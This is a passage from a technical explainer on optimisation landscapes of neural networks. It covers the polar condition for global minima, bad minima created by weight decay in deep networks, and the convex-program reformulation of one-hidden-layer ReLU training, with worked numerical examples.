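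1. Suppose there are more than M subnetworks, none of them zero. Their outputs are more than M vectors in a space of M dimensions, so there are numbers βᵢ, not all zero, with Σβᵢφ(wᵢ) = 0.
2. Flip all the signs if necessary, so that Σβᵢθ(wᵢ) ≤ 0. The penalties are positive, so at least one βᵢ is negative. Scale the βᵢ so that the smallest is −1.
3. Multiply wᵢ by (1 + γβᵢ)^(1/p) for every i, and raise γ from 0 to 1. This multiplies the output and the penalty of subnetwork i by 1 + γβᵢ. Z stays the same, the total penalty does not rise, and at γ = 1 at least one subnetwork has vanished.

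As in the two-weight problem, the training objective is never below a convex function of the outputs, here ℓ(Z) + λΩ(Z). When r ≥ M, the objective and this function have the same minimum value. The convex problem can rarely be solved directly, because evaluating Ω is generally a hard non-convex problem. Haeffele and Vidal use the convex problem only to analyse the original.

### The polar condition

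Let Q = −∇ℓ(Z)/λ, where the gradient is with respect to the outputs. For the squared loss ½‖Y − Z‖², Q is the residual Y − Z divided by λ. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Two conditions together certify a global minimum:

- Balance: ⟨Q, φ(wᵢ)⟩ = θ(wᵢ) for every subnetwork i in the network.
- Polar condition: ⟨Q, φ(w)⟩ ≤ θ(w) for every possible setting w of a subnetwork's weights.

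Adding a new subnetwork with weights t^(1/p)w, for a small t > 0, changes the outputs by tφ(w). To first order, the loss falls by λt⟨Q, φ(w)⟩, while the penalty rises by λtθ(w). The polar condition holds when, for every w, this decrease in the loss is no larger than the increase in the penalty. Equivalently, the polar of Q, defined as the largest value of ⟨Q, φ(w)⟩ over all w with θ(w) ≤ 1, is at most 1.

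The proof that the two conditions are sufficient takes three lines. Let w′ⱼ be the weights and Z′ the outputs of any other network, with any number of subnetworks.

- Because ℓ is convex, ℓ(Z′) ≥ ℓ(Z) − λ⟨Q, Z′⟩ + λ⟨Q, Z⟩.
- By the polar condition, ⟨Q, Z′⟩ ≤ Σθ(w′ⱼ). By balance, ⟨Q, Z⟩ = Σθ(wᵢ).
- Substituting both gives ℓ(Z′) + λΣθ(w′ⱼ) ≥ ℓ(Z) + λΣθ(wᵢ).

So a point that meets both conditions is a global minimum, and no wider network of the same kind can do better.

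Balance holds at every critical point. Multiplying wᵢ by (1 + t)^(1/p) changes the objective at the rate λ(θ(wᵢ) − ⟨Q, φ(wᵢ)⟩) at t = 0, and this rate must be zero at a critical point. The argument holds for ReLU units despite their kinks, because this scaling never switches a unit on or off. So at a critical point, only the polar condition needs to be checked, whatever the value of r.

### A local minimum with a zero subnetwork

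Haeffele and Vidal's first main theorem is that a local minimum is global if all the weights of at least one subnetwork are zero. Replacing that subnetwork's weights by t^(1/p)w, for any w, is a small change when t is small, and it alters the objective by λt(θ(w) − ⟨Q, φ(w)⟩) to first order. At a local minimum this first-order change cannot be negative, so the polar condition holds, and balance holds at any critical point.

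Because the degrees are equal, the gain and the penalty are both proportional to t. A penalty of lower degree would outweigh the gain for small weights, so a zero subnetwork would give no information about larger weights.

As with deep linear networks, the guarantee does not extend from local minima to all critical points. The origin is a critical point whenever p ≥ 2, but it is a global minimum only if it passes the polar test.

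The theorem explains how weight decay removes the half-plane of bad local minima of the single ReLU unit a·max(b, 0) with target 1. At these points the unit is inactive, so shrinking its weights now lowers the objective. The unit shrinks to the origin, which is not a local minimum either when λ < 1, and from there it can grow in a direction that lowers the objective further.

A corollary extends the test to local minima in which no subnetwork is zero. Appending a zero subnetwork changes neither the outputs nor the penalty. If the enlarged network is still at a local minimum, the original point is a global minimum.

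### A path from everywhere when r exceeds M

By the second main theorem, if r > M, there is a path from any starting point to a global minimum along which the objective never increases. The proof is short with weight decay. The region that can be reached from the starting point without the objective rising above its starting value has a lowest point, which is a local minimum except in pathological cases. If some subnetwork is zero at that point, the first theorem implies that the point is a global minimum.

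If no subnetwork is zero, there are more than M non-zero output vectors, and the rescaling step applies. Balance gives Σβᵢθ(wᵢ) = ⟨Q, Σβᵢφ(wᵢ)⟩ = 0, so the objective stays constant while one subnetwork shrinks to zero. The end point lies in the same valley and has the same lowest value, so it is also a local minimum, and because it has a zero subnetwork, it is a global minimum.

Bad local minima can remain alongside these paths even with weight decay. For example, consider a network with one input and two training examples, where the target is 1 for x = 1 and 2 for x = −1. Each unit computes u·max(vx, 0), and the objective is the loss ½‖Y − Z‖² plus weight decay with λ = 0.5. A unit with v > 0 is active only on the first example, and a unit with v < 0 only on the second. Since M = 2, the theorem applies to a network with three units.

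When all three units have u = v = 1/√6, their outputs on the first example add up to 0.5, and the output on the second is 0. The objective is 0.125 + 2 + 0.25 = 2.375. This point is a local minimum because small changes keep every v positive, so the second output stays at 0, and 0.5 is the best first output once the penalty is included. The global minimum has outputs 0.5 and 1.5 and objective 1.25. Gradient descent with small steps, started from small positive weights, ends at this local minimum or an equivalent one.

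The path out begins by scaling the weights of one unit by √(1 − γ) and those of another by √(1 + γ), with γ rising from 0 to 1. The objective stays flat along this stretch because the total output and the total penalty do not change, and at γ = 1 the first unit is zero. Setting that unit's weights to u = t and v = −t then changes the objective by −1.5t² + 0.5t⁴, which falls until t² = 1.5, where the objective is 1.25. Gradient descent would not find this route, because the gradient is zero along the flat stretch.

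### The meta-algorithm

Haeffele and Vidal turn the proof into a procedure that one can wrap around any method for finding local minima:

1. Descend to a local minimum.
2. If some subnetwork is zero, stop, because the point is a global minimum.
3. If the outputs of the subnetworks are linearly dependent, rescale the subnetworks as in the proof until one vanishes, and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, append a zero subnetwork and return to step 1.

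The number of subnetworks never exceeds M + 1, since step 4 happens only when the outputs are independent, and at most M vectors can be. (The algorithm box in the 2015 paper prints the rescaling factor as 1 − βᵢ. The proof uses 1 + βᵢ, which is the version that makes a subnetwork vanish.)

On the two-example problem, suppose the procedure starts with one unit that has positive weights. Descent brings its output to 0.5 on the first example. No unit is zero and a single non-zero output is independent, so the procedure appends a zero unit. The enlarged network is not at a local minimum, and descent brings the new unit's output to 1.5 on the second example. The two outputs are independent, so the procedure appends a third unit, also zero. The network is now at a local minimum with a zero unit, so the procedure stops at r = 3 = M + 1.

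The difficulty is in step 1. Just after step 4 the new subnetwork is zero, and its gradient is also zero if p ≥ 2, so a gradient method cannot move it. For matrix factorisation, Vidal and colleagues therefore alternate between descending to a critical point and, when a singular-value test fails, adding the hidden unit obtained from that test. This version needs only critical points, which optimisation methods can usually find, rather than local minima.

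### When the polar condition is also necessary

A global minimum can fail the polar test if r is small, because the test compares the network with wider ones. Once r ≥ M, every global minimum passes. If one failed, adding some new subnetwork with a small weight would strictly lower the objective. The enlarged network would have more than M subnetworks, so rescaling could remove one without changing the outputs or raising the penalty. That would leave a network of the original size r with a lower objective than the global minimum, which is impossible.

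| | r < M | r ≥ M |
|---|---|---|
| A critical point passes the polar test | global minimum | global minimum |
| A critical point fails the polar test | may still be the global minimum for that r | not a global minimum |

Below M, the test can fail either because training stopped at a bad point or because the network is too small and has already reached its best point. In either case, adding the subnetwork that attains the polar, with a small weight, lowers the objective.

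The threshold M is a worst case. Linear units with weight decay, which factorise a matrix as Z = UVᵀ, need only as many hidden units as the matrix's smaller dimension. At a critical point (Y − Z)V = λU and (Y − Z)ᵀU = λV, and multiplying these equations by Uᵀ and Vᵀ shows that UᵀU = VᵀV. Suppose the number of units r is at least the smaller dimension of Y. If U and V have rank r, then r equals that dimension and every singular value of Y − Z is λ, so the polar is 1 and the point is a global minimum. If they have lower rank, some combination of hidden units is zero in both factors. Vidal and colleagues note that the first theorem covers this case, so a local minimum of this kind is also global. Every local minimum is therefore global, which is a stronger guarantee than the general theorem's result about paths and requires far fewer units.

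### The target diag(3, 1) with weight decay

Take the target Y = diag(3, 1) from the linear networks, with X equal to the identity, and add weight decay with λ = 0.5:

½‖Y − UVᵀ‖² + 0.25(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).

The polar of Q is the largest singular value of Y − UVᵀ, divided by 0.5. At a critical point, each singular value of Y is either missing from UVᵀ or reduced by 0.5. For r = 1, UVᵀ can therefore be diag(2.5, 0), diag(0, 0.5) or 0. For r = 2, it can also be diag(2.5, 0.5).

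With one hidden unit, the global minimum is diag(2.5, 0). Its loss is ½(0.25 + 1) = 0.625 and its penalty is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, for a total objective of 1.875. The residual is diag(0.5, 1), so the polar is 1/0.5 = 2. The point therefore fails the test even though it is globally optimal for one unit.

The unit to add comes from the singular vectors for the residual's largest singular value, which both lie along the second axis. Giving the new unit the weight t on that axis in both factors changes the objective by −0.5t² + 0.5t⁴. The lowest value is at t² = 0.5, where the product is diag(2.5, 0.5) and the objective is 1.75. The residual is now diag(0.5, 0.5) and the polar is exactly 1, so the point is the global minimum for r = 2 and for every larger r. The general theorem, with M = 4, does not guarantee even a path until there are five units.

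A ReLU network has the same minimum on these data. Its outputs are Σuᵢmax(vᵢ, 0)ᵀ, and setting the negative entries of vᵢ to zero cannot lengthen it, so the ReLU network cannot reach a lower objective value than the linear one. It can produce diag(2.5, 0.5) at the same objective value because the optimal vᵢ have no negative entries.

### How far from the minimum is a point that fails?

Tadipatri, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks*, turned the test into a bound on the remaining error, extending earlier bounds of Haeffele and Vidal for matrix factorisation. Let ρ be the polar of Q at a critical point, and let Z* minimise the convex problem. Then

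F − F* ≤ λΩ(Z*)(ρ − 1),

where F is the objective at the point and F* is the minimum over networks of any width. The proof repeats the three lines above with ⟨Q, Z*⟩ ≤ ρΩ(Z*) in place of the polar condition. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least α in every direction, one can subtract (α/2)‖Z* − Z‖² from the right-hand side. The squared loss here has α = 1.

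In the example, Z* = diag(2.5, 0.5), so Ω(Z*) = 3 and λΩ(Z*) = 1.5.

| Product | Objective | Polar ρ | True gap | Bound | Bound with strong convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| diag(2.5, 0) | 1.875 | 2 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 1.375 |
| diag(0, 0.5) | 4.875 | 6 | 3.125 | 7.5 | 4.375 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.25 | 7.5 | 4.25 |

The bound is correct but loose, especially near the optimum. At diag(2.5, 0), it is twelve times the true gap. It treats all of Z* as if it lay in the worst direction, although only 0.5 of the total 3 does. This replaces ⟨Q, Z*⟩ = 3.5 with ρΩ(Z*) = 6, which accounts for the whole difference between the strong-convexity bound and the true gap.

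Z* is unknown in practice, but if the loss is never negative, then λΩ(Z*) ≤ F*, and the bound becomes F* ≥ F/ρ. Evaluating this bound at diag(2.5, 0) is enough to prove that no network has an objective below 1.875/2 ≈ 0.94.

Squared loss allows a better lower bound. Let R be any matrix with ⟨R, φ(w)⟩ ≤ λθ(w) for all w. Expanding ½‖Y − Z − R‖² ≥ 0 gives ½‖Y − Z‖² ≥ ⟨R, Y − Z⟩ − ½‖R‖², and the penalty is at least ⟨R, Z⟩. Adding these inequalities shows that the objective is at least ⟨R, Y⟩ − ½‖R‖² for every network of any width. At diag(2.5, 0), the residual diag(0.5, 1) exceeds the limit on R by a factor of 2. Halving it gives a bound of about 1.09. Capping its singular values at 0.5 instead gives R = diag(0.5, 0.5) and a bound of 1.75, which is the exact minimum.

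*Training Under Challenge* (2026) lists a certificate of this type for a small homogeneous ReLU network trained on top of a frozen one. The trained network's objective value is an upper bound on the global minimum, and a "certified polar-dual floor" is a lower bound.

Tadipatri and colleagues use the gap bound to estimate how well a trained network does on new data. At any critical point, they bound the difference between the training objective and its expected value on new data by two terms. The first is proportional to λΩ(ρ − 1) and vanishes at a global minimum. The second becomes small once the number of examples is large compared with the number of weights.

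They also relax the scaling assumption. The output and the penalty need only scale together with some of a subnetwork's weights, provided that the outputs stay bounded when the penalty is at most 1. This admits a single layer of attention heads, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a text. A head computes VX·softmax(Xᵀz), which scales with V but not with z, and they require |z| ≤ 1. The polar test and the gap bound still hold, but the theorem about zero subnetworks does not carry over unchanged, because a head with V = 0 still has some value of z, and small changes to the weights can only test heads whose z is close to that value.

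### Limits of the framework

Haeffele and Vidal warn that their results can be hard to apply. Common training methods guarantee at best a critical point, while both main theorems concern local minima, and it can be difficult to decide whether a critical point is a local minimum. The polar test avoids that question, but computing the polar is also a non-convex problem. For linear units with weight decay, it requires only one singular value. For a ReLU unit, one must maximise over all directions v, and each direction activates a different subset of the examples. For a deep subnetwork, it requires training a new subnetwork to global optimality to match the residual. Haeffele and Vidal say this is often the limiting factor in practice.

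Upper bounds on the polar are easier to compute than the polar itself, but they can be too loose to confirm that a point is a global minimum. In the ReLU case, Tadipatri and colleagues multiply the size of each example's residual by the size of its input and average the products. If this average is at most λ, the polar condition holds. In the diag(3, 1) example, where the loss is a sum instead of an average, the corresponding quantity at the global minimum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is twice λ. The global minimum therefore fails this test, although it passes the exact one.

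The required width is also very large. With 50,000 images and ten outputs, M is 500,000, and the path theorem needs more than M subnetworks, each with its own weights. Haeffele and Vidal stress that M is a bound for the most general case and that particular choices of φ and θ can need far fewer subnetworks, as matrix factorisation does.

The units of a standard deep network share the layers below them, so the network fits the framework only as a single subnetwork, with r = 1. Haeffele and Vidal discuss AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which fits once one removes its response normalisation layers, since these are not positively homogeneous. But applying the test then means checking whether adding a second complete network of the same architecture in parallel could lower the objective. A well-trained network could easily fail this test and still be the best possible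 network of its size.

They also suggest that homogeneity partly explains why networks with ReLUs train faster and perform better than networks with sigmoid activations. The theorems do not establish this, since those networks had r = 1 and typically used either no weight penalty or ordinary weight decay, whose degree does not match a deep network's. Two of their proposals, using penalties whose degree matches the network's and building networks from many simple subnetworks in parallel, can be tested. Vidal and colleagues still listed the restriction to parallel subnetworks of fixed depth and width as the main gap in the theory, and named varying both as the next step.

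## Why can ordinary weight decay create bad minima in networks with three or more weight matrices?

The guarantees for parallel networks require a penalty whose degree matches the network's, which weight decay does only when there are two weight matrices. With three or more, weight decay of any positive strength makes the origin a local minimum, even when much better points exist.

### Near zero, the penalty outweighs the fit

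Haeffele and Vidal prove that the origin is a local minimum for any convex loss and any network of degree p, parallel or not, whose penalty has a lower degree and is positive wherever the output is non-zero. Multiplying a set of weights by a small number t shrinks the output in proportion to tᵖ, so the loss can fall below its value at the origin by at most a multiple of tᵖ. Weight decay adds a multiple of t². With three matrices and t = 0.01, the possible reduction in loss is of order 10⁻⁶ and the added penalty is of order 10⁻⁴. Extra width does not remove this minimum, because the proof does not depend on the number of units.

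For weight decay of strength λ, we can also estimate how far from the origin this effect extends. Let s be the largest first-order decrease in the loss that weights of norm 1 can produce. Because the loss is convex, the objective at any weights of norm ρ is at least its value at the origin plus λρ² − sρᴸ. So for L ≥ 3, the origin minimizes the objective within a distance of (λ/s)^(1/(L−2)).

With two matrices, the origin is never a bad local minimum, because the same bound is (λ − s)ρ², whose sign does not depend on ρ. If λ ≥ s, the origin is a global minimum. If λ < s, some arbitrarily small weights lower the objective, so the origin is not a local minimum.

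A penalty of too high a degree causes a different problem, which Haeffele and Vidal illustrate with matrix factorisation. Suppose each unit outputs uv, the outputs must sum to 1, and the penalty on each unit is u⁴ + v⁴. A single unit with u = v = 1 has a penalty of 2. Splitting the output equally among r units reduces the total penalty to 2/r, so the objective keeps falling as the network gets wider, and the penalty doesn't limit its size. With weight decay, the total is 2 for every r.

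### Three weights with target 1

The smallest example has one weight in each of three layers:

(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + c(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), with c > 0.

Let z be the product. Setting the gradient to zero gives c·wᵢ² = z(1 − z) for each i, so at every critical point the three weights have the same magnitude w. Apart from the origin, they also have a positive product. It is therefore enough to study

(w³ − 1)² + 3cw² for w ≥ 0,

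whose derivative is zero at w = 0 and wherever w − w⁴ = c. The quantity w − w⁴ rises from 0 to a maximum of about 0.4725 at w ≈ 0.630, then falls back to 0 at w = 1. For c below 0.4725 there are therefore two positive solutions. The smaller is a saddle and the larger is a local minimum.

| c | Saddle at w | Objective there | Non-zero minimum at w | Objective there | Objective at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
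| 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.001 | 0.964 | 0.290 | 1 |
| 0.397 | 0.432 | 1.067 | 0.794 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.436 | 1.069 | 0.791 | 1.006 | 1 |
| 0.4725 | 0.630 | 1.125 | merged with the saddle | | 1 |

At c = 0.1 the origin is a bad minimum. At c = 0.4 it is the global minimum, and the non-zero point is a bad minimum. The global minimum switches between them when the objective at the non-zero point equals 1, its value at the origin. Substituting c = w − w⁴ into that equation gives w³ = ½ and c = 2^(−4/3) ≈ 0.397. Above c ≈ 0.4725 the origin is the only minimum.

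The barrier around the origin at c = 0.1 is only 0.001 high, but gradient flow cannot cross it, so three equal weights that start below 0.100 shrink to zero. With c above about 0.01, weights that start at 0.01 never reach the target, though they eventually do without weight decay.

With two weights, the best product is 1 − c, which shrinks smoothly to zero at c = 1. With three weights, it falls from 1 to ½ as c rises to 0.397, and then jumps to 0. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, treat these drops to zero as phase transitions, as in physics. The transition is second-order (continuous) with one hidden layer and first-order (a jump) with more.

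### A test for every critical point

The full classification for matrices is due to Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. They study

‖W_L⋯W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ_L‖W_L‖²,

which is the training objective of a deep linear network with orthonormal inputs. The target Y and the widths can be anything, except that the case in which every layer has width 1 needs the separate calculation above.

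At a critical point, the rescaled matrices √λᵢ·Wᵢ all have the same singular values, and their singular vectors line up with those of Y. Each singular value σ is paired with a singular value y of Y and satisfies

σ^(2L−1) − √Λ·y·σ^(L−1) + Λσ = 0,

where Λ is the product of all the λᵢ. If every λᵢ equals c, then σ = √c·w, where w is a singular value of each weight matrix, and the equation reduces to

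w = 0 or y·w^(L−2) − w^(2L−2) = c.

When L = 3 and y = 1, this is the equation from the three-weight example. If the penalties differ, their geometric mean replaces c. For L ≥ 3, the equation has two positive roots when c is below a threshold c*(y), one when c equals it, and none when c is above it. For L = 3, c*(y) ≈ 0.4725·y^(4/3).

Suppose a critical point has r non-zero singular values. For L ≥ 3, its type is as follows.

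- It is a strict saddle if some non-zero w is the smaller of two roots, or if the paired values of y are not the r largest.
- It is a local minimum if every non-zero w is the larger of two roots and the paired values of y are the r largest. It is a global minimum if, in addition, every w, including those equal to zero, minimises (xᴸ − y)² + Lcx² over x ≥ 0 for its own y. Otherwise it is a bad local minimum.
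- It is a non-strict saddle if the paired values of y are the r largest and some w is a single positive root, which requires c = c*(y).

These conditions are necessary and sufficient among critical points. Chen and colleagues note that with two matrices, every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

The target is again diag(3, 1), now with three 2×2 weight matrices and c = 0.1. The table omits critical points that use a smaller root, all of which are strict saddles.

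| Product | Objective | Type |
|---|---|---|
| diag(2.93, 0.90) | 0.91 | global minimum |
| diag(2.93, 0) | 1.62 | bad local minimum |
| diag(0, 0.90) | 9.29 | strict saddle |
| 0 | 10 | bad local minimum |

Weight decay turns the saddle at diag(3, 0) into a local minimum at diag(2.93, 0), because learning the second direction requires all three matrices to grow from zero in that direction, as in the three-weight example.

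The product diag(0, 0.90) is a saddle rather than a minimum because it uses only the weaker direction, and the network can reuse the same hidden units for the stronger one. At this point, the middle matrix has a singular value of w ≈ 0.964. Changing one entry of each outer matrix by t connects those hidden units to the first input and the first output, which changes the objective by 2w(1 − 3)t² ≈ −3.9t² to leading order. The corresponding change at diag(2.93, 0) has the factor (3 − 1) instead of (1 − 3), so it raises the objective.

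Chen and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for every critical point to be a local minimum or a strict saddle. The penalty strength c must differ from c*(yᵢ) for each of the k largest singular values yᵢ of Y, where k is the smallest width in the network. In the diag(3, 1) example, only c ≈ 0.4725 and c ≈ 2.044 violate this condition. When it holds, gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, but that minimum may be a bad one.

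Orthonormal inputs are a restrictive assumption under weight decay. Without a penalty, one can transform any full-rank inputs into orthonormal ones and absorb the transformation into W₁, but with weight decay this changes the norm of W₁ and therefore the problem.

### How many global minima, and how sharp

Kamber and Parhi prove that, with equal penalties and hidden layers wide enough to represent any matrix, all global minima have the same product of weight matrices unless a singular value of Y lies exactly where the zero and non-zero solutions tie. This exception covers only a measure-zero set of targets. For diag(3, 1) and three matrices, the ties occur at c ≈ 0.397 and c ≈ 1.717. Between these values, the best network learns only the first direction, and above 1.717 it outputs zero. The theorem does not limit the number of bad minima, because it covers only global ones.

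They also measure sharpness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In the unpenalised three-weight problem (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², global minima can be arbitrarily sharp. The largest eigenvalue is 6 at (1, 1, 1) but about 202 at (10, 0.1, 1). Weight decay removes this variation. For L scalar weights with a non-zero best product, every global minimum has L − 1 eigenvalues equal to 4c and one equal to 2Lw^(2L−2) + 4c − 2Lc. In the example with c = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.4 and 4.98.

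The formula does not hold at the origin, where all the eigenvalues are 2c, or 0.2 in the example. The bad minimum is therefore much flatter than the global one, so a search for flat minima would favour the wrong point.

For matrices, Kamber and Parhi show that each layer has the same norm g at every global minimum, again outside the exceptional set. At these minima, the Hessian eigenvalues sum to at least 2L‖P‖²/g² + 2cN, where P is the product of the weight matrices and N is the number of weights. The bound is exact for three scalar weights, but it is not known whether some global minimum attains it in general.

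### Penalties of matching degree

Replacing weight decay with c(|w₁|³ + |w₂|³ + |w₃|³) removes the bad minimum in the three-weight problem. Near the origin, along equal positive weights, the objective changes by (3c − 2)w³. This is negative when c < 2/3, so the origin is not a minimum. Every other critical point then has the product 1 − 3c/2 and is a global minimum. If c ≥ 2/3, the origin is the global minimum.

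A network that starts with small weights still escapes only slowly, as it does without any penalty.

The path norm is another penalty with the right degree. It is the square root of the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the squared product of the weights along each path. With L matrices it has degree L. For the three-weight network it is |w₁w₂w₃|, which makes the objective convex in the product w₁w₂w₃. In *Path Regularization*, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) use a penalty of this kind on parallel ReLU networks with several layers and prove that the training problem has an exact convex reformulation.

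### Does the origin matter in practice?

The size of the basin around the bad minimum at zero depends strongly on network depth. In a chain of L equal weights with target 1 and a typical weight decay strength of c = 10⁻⁴, the weights shrink to zero unless they start above roughly c^(1/(L−2)), and the loss barrier is about (L − 2)·c^(L/(L−2)) high.

| Weight matrices L | Weights must start above | Barrier height |
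|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.00008 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.003 |

The region around zero where training gets trapped is negligible with three matrices, but with fifty it covers most of the range between zero and the solution. Wide networks are harder to judge, because individual weights can be small while their matrices have singular values near 1 or above.

Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, analyse deep linear networks of any width with a single output, arbitrary inputs, weight decay and random noise on the hidden units, such as dropout. With one hidden layer, the origin is either the global minimum or a saddle. With two or more, it is always a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian. Biases do not change these results if the inputs and targets have mean zero. Ziyin, Li and Meng argue that common initialisations, which choose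 weights of size about 1/√width, can place a network in the origin's basin when the inputs and targets are only weakly correlated.

Their evidence from a standard network is suggestive but indirect. As they increased weight decay, the performance of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset fell to the level of a model that has learned nothing. A linear regressor's performance never fell that far. The theorem does not cover ResNet18, which has skip connections and normalisation layers. The collapse also does not show that training ended at a bad minimum, because the trivial solution may be the best one when weight decay is strong enough.

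Kamber and Parhi's experiments with three and four matrices give a clearer sign of difficulty. They used 5,000 steps of gradient descent to factorise random matrices, and the product collapsed to zero when weight decay exceeded the predicted strength. Because bad minima exist, they chose each plotted result through an exhaustive search over training settings.

Bad minima also cause hysteresis, meaning that the weights depend on earlier values of the penalty c as well as its current value. In the three-weight example, as c rises slowly from zero, the weights stay at the non-zero minimum until c ≈ 0.4725, although the origin is better from 0.397 onwards. They then move to the origin and stay there if c falls, as long as it remains positive.

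Randomness in training can move a network out of a bad minimum. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) analyses how noise carries a deep linear network over the barrier, and proposes this as the cause of grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data rises sharply long after it has fitted its training data. The paper also reports coexisting minima and noise-driven escapes in nonlinear networks. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) links the jumps that occur when the penalty changes with networks learning or losing individual features.

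## How can a ReLU network with one hidden layer be trained to its global minimum through a convex program?

With one hidden layer, weight decay has the same degree of homogeneity as the network, so the convex problem underlying parallel networks also exists here. It is usually too hard to solve directly, but ReLU networks with a single output are an exception. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) rewrote the convex problem with finitely many variables. A standard solver can then find its minimum, and a simple formula turns the solution into the weights of a globally optimal network.

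### From a network to a convex program

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the N inputs, each with d entries, and let y be the list of targets. Hidden unit j has a vector of incoming weights vⱼ and one outgoing weight uⱼ. Training a network of m units minimises

½|Σⱼ uⱼ max(Xvⱼ, 0) − y|² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (|vⱼ|² + uⱼ²),

where the maximum applies to each entry. To include a bias, one adds an input that always equals 1. The convex program follows in three steps.

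1. Rescaling. As in the two-weight problem, the lowest penalty for a given output occurs at |vⱼ| = |uⱼ|, where it equals λ|uⱼ||vⱼ|. Let g = |uⱼ|vⱼ. The unit's output is max(Xg, 0) or its negative, and its penalty is λ|g|. The sum of squares has become a sum of lengths, and the product of two weights has gone.
2. Patterns. The only remaining source of non-convexity is the ReLU. The activation pattern of a unit is the list of examples on which it is active, which we can write as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each active example and a 0 for every other. A unit's pattern changes only when v crosses one of the N planes on which some example gives xᵢᵀv = 0. Only finitely many patterns D₁, …, D_K can therefore occur.
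3. Cones. The vectors v with pattern Dᵢ satisfy the linear inequalities (2Dᵢ − I)Xv ≥ 0, which define a cone. Inside the cone max(Xv, 0) = DᵢXv, which is linear in v. If two units share a cone and their outgoing weights have the same sign, adding their vectors g gives a single unit with the same total output. By the triangle inequality, its penalty is no higher. Each cone therefore needs at most one vector gᵢ for positive outgoing weights and one vector hᵢ for negative ones.

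The resulting program is to minimise

½|Σᵢ DᵢX(gᵢ − hᵢ) − y|² + λ Σᵢ (|gᵢ| + |hᵢ|)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xgᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xhᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear. Statisticians call a penalty of this form a group lasso, and use it because it sets whole vectors to zero.

Each non-zero gᵢ gives one hidden unit with incoming weights gᵢ/√|gᵢ| and outgoing weight √|gᵢ|. Each non-zero hᵢ gives a unit with incoming weights hᵢ/√|hᵢ| and outgoing weight −√|hᵢ|.

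Let m* be the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any optimal solution of the convex program. Pilanci and Ergen prove that the minimum training objective of a network with at least m* hidden units equals the minimum of the convex program. They bound m* by N in one place and by N + 1 in another. The smaller bound holds, because the rescaling procedure for parallel networks can remove a unit whenever there are more than N. If the network has fewer than m* units, the convex program's minimum is still a lower bound on its training objective, but the network cannot reach it.

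The theorem also holds for other convex losses. Pilanci and Ergen proved the theorem by taking the dual of the training problem and then the dual of that dual. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) proved it without duality in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* by working directly with the cones.

### Two examples on opposite sides of zero

Take the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 again, now both with target 1, λ = 0.25 and no bias. The sign of the incoming weight v decides which example a unit is active on, so there are two patterns, and the cones are the two half-lines. The vectors hᵢ are zero at the optimum, since they would push the outputs away from the targets. This leaves

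½(g₁ − 1)² + ½(−g₂ − 1)² + 0.25(|g₁| + |g₂|), with g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≤ 0.

The minimum is at g₁ = 0.75 and g₂ = −0.75. Each example contributes 0.03125 to the loss and 0.1875 to the penalty, for a total objective of 0.4375. The recovery formula gives two units, so m* = 2. Both have u ≈ 0.866, and their v values are about 0.866 and −0.866. A single unit can fit only one of the examples, and the lowest objective it can reach is 0.71875.

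Gradient descent on two units can also get stuck at the same kind of bad local minimum as in the earlier example. If both units start with small positive weights, the outputs end at 0.75 and 0, and the objective is 0.21875 + 0.5 = 0.71875. Adding more units on the positive side leads to the same value.

With three units, the theorem on parallel networks guarantees a non-increasing path out of this minimum because 3 > N, but two units are enough on these data. As before, the path frees one unit while the objective stays at 0.71875, then grows that unit on the negative side until the objective reaches 0.4375. Plain gradient descent does not follow this path because it cannot move along the flat stretch.

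Extra width does make the trap easier to avoid. Suppose all weights start small, the outgoing weights are positive, and each incoming weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. All m units then start on the same side with probability 2^(1−m), which is 50% for two units, 25% for three and about 0.2% for ten. If both sides have a unit, gradient flow reaches the optimum. Pilanci and Ergen saw the same tendency when they trained networks with a bias term on five one-dimensional points, running stochastic gradient descent ten times at each of the widths 8, 15 and 50. Narrow networks got stuck at local minima, and more runs reached the convex optimum as the width grew.

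### The number of patterns

The program has 2dK variables and 2NK linear inequalities, so its size depends on the number of patterns K. Let r be the rank of X, which is at most d. Then

K ≤ 2 Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k = 0, …, r − 1,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The bound is exact for inputs in general position. For 300 examples, it gives 600 patterns at rank 2, 89,702 at rank 3, and about 10¹⁷ at rank 10.

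Pilanci and Ergen give the complexity of a standard interior-point solver as O(d³r³(N/r)^(3r)). This is polynomial in N for a fixed rank r, which is the sense of "polynomial-time" in their subtitle, but exponential in r. They note that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on rank unless P = NP. The best earlier exact method they cite, a search over all the linear regions of the network, has complexity O(2ᵐN^(dm)), with an exponent that grows with both the number of units m and the input dimension d.

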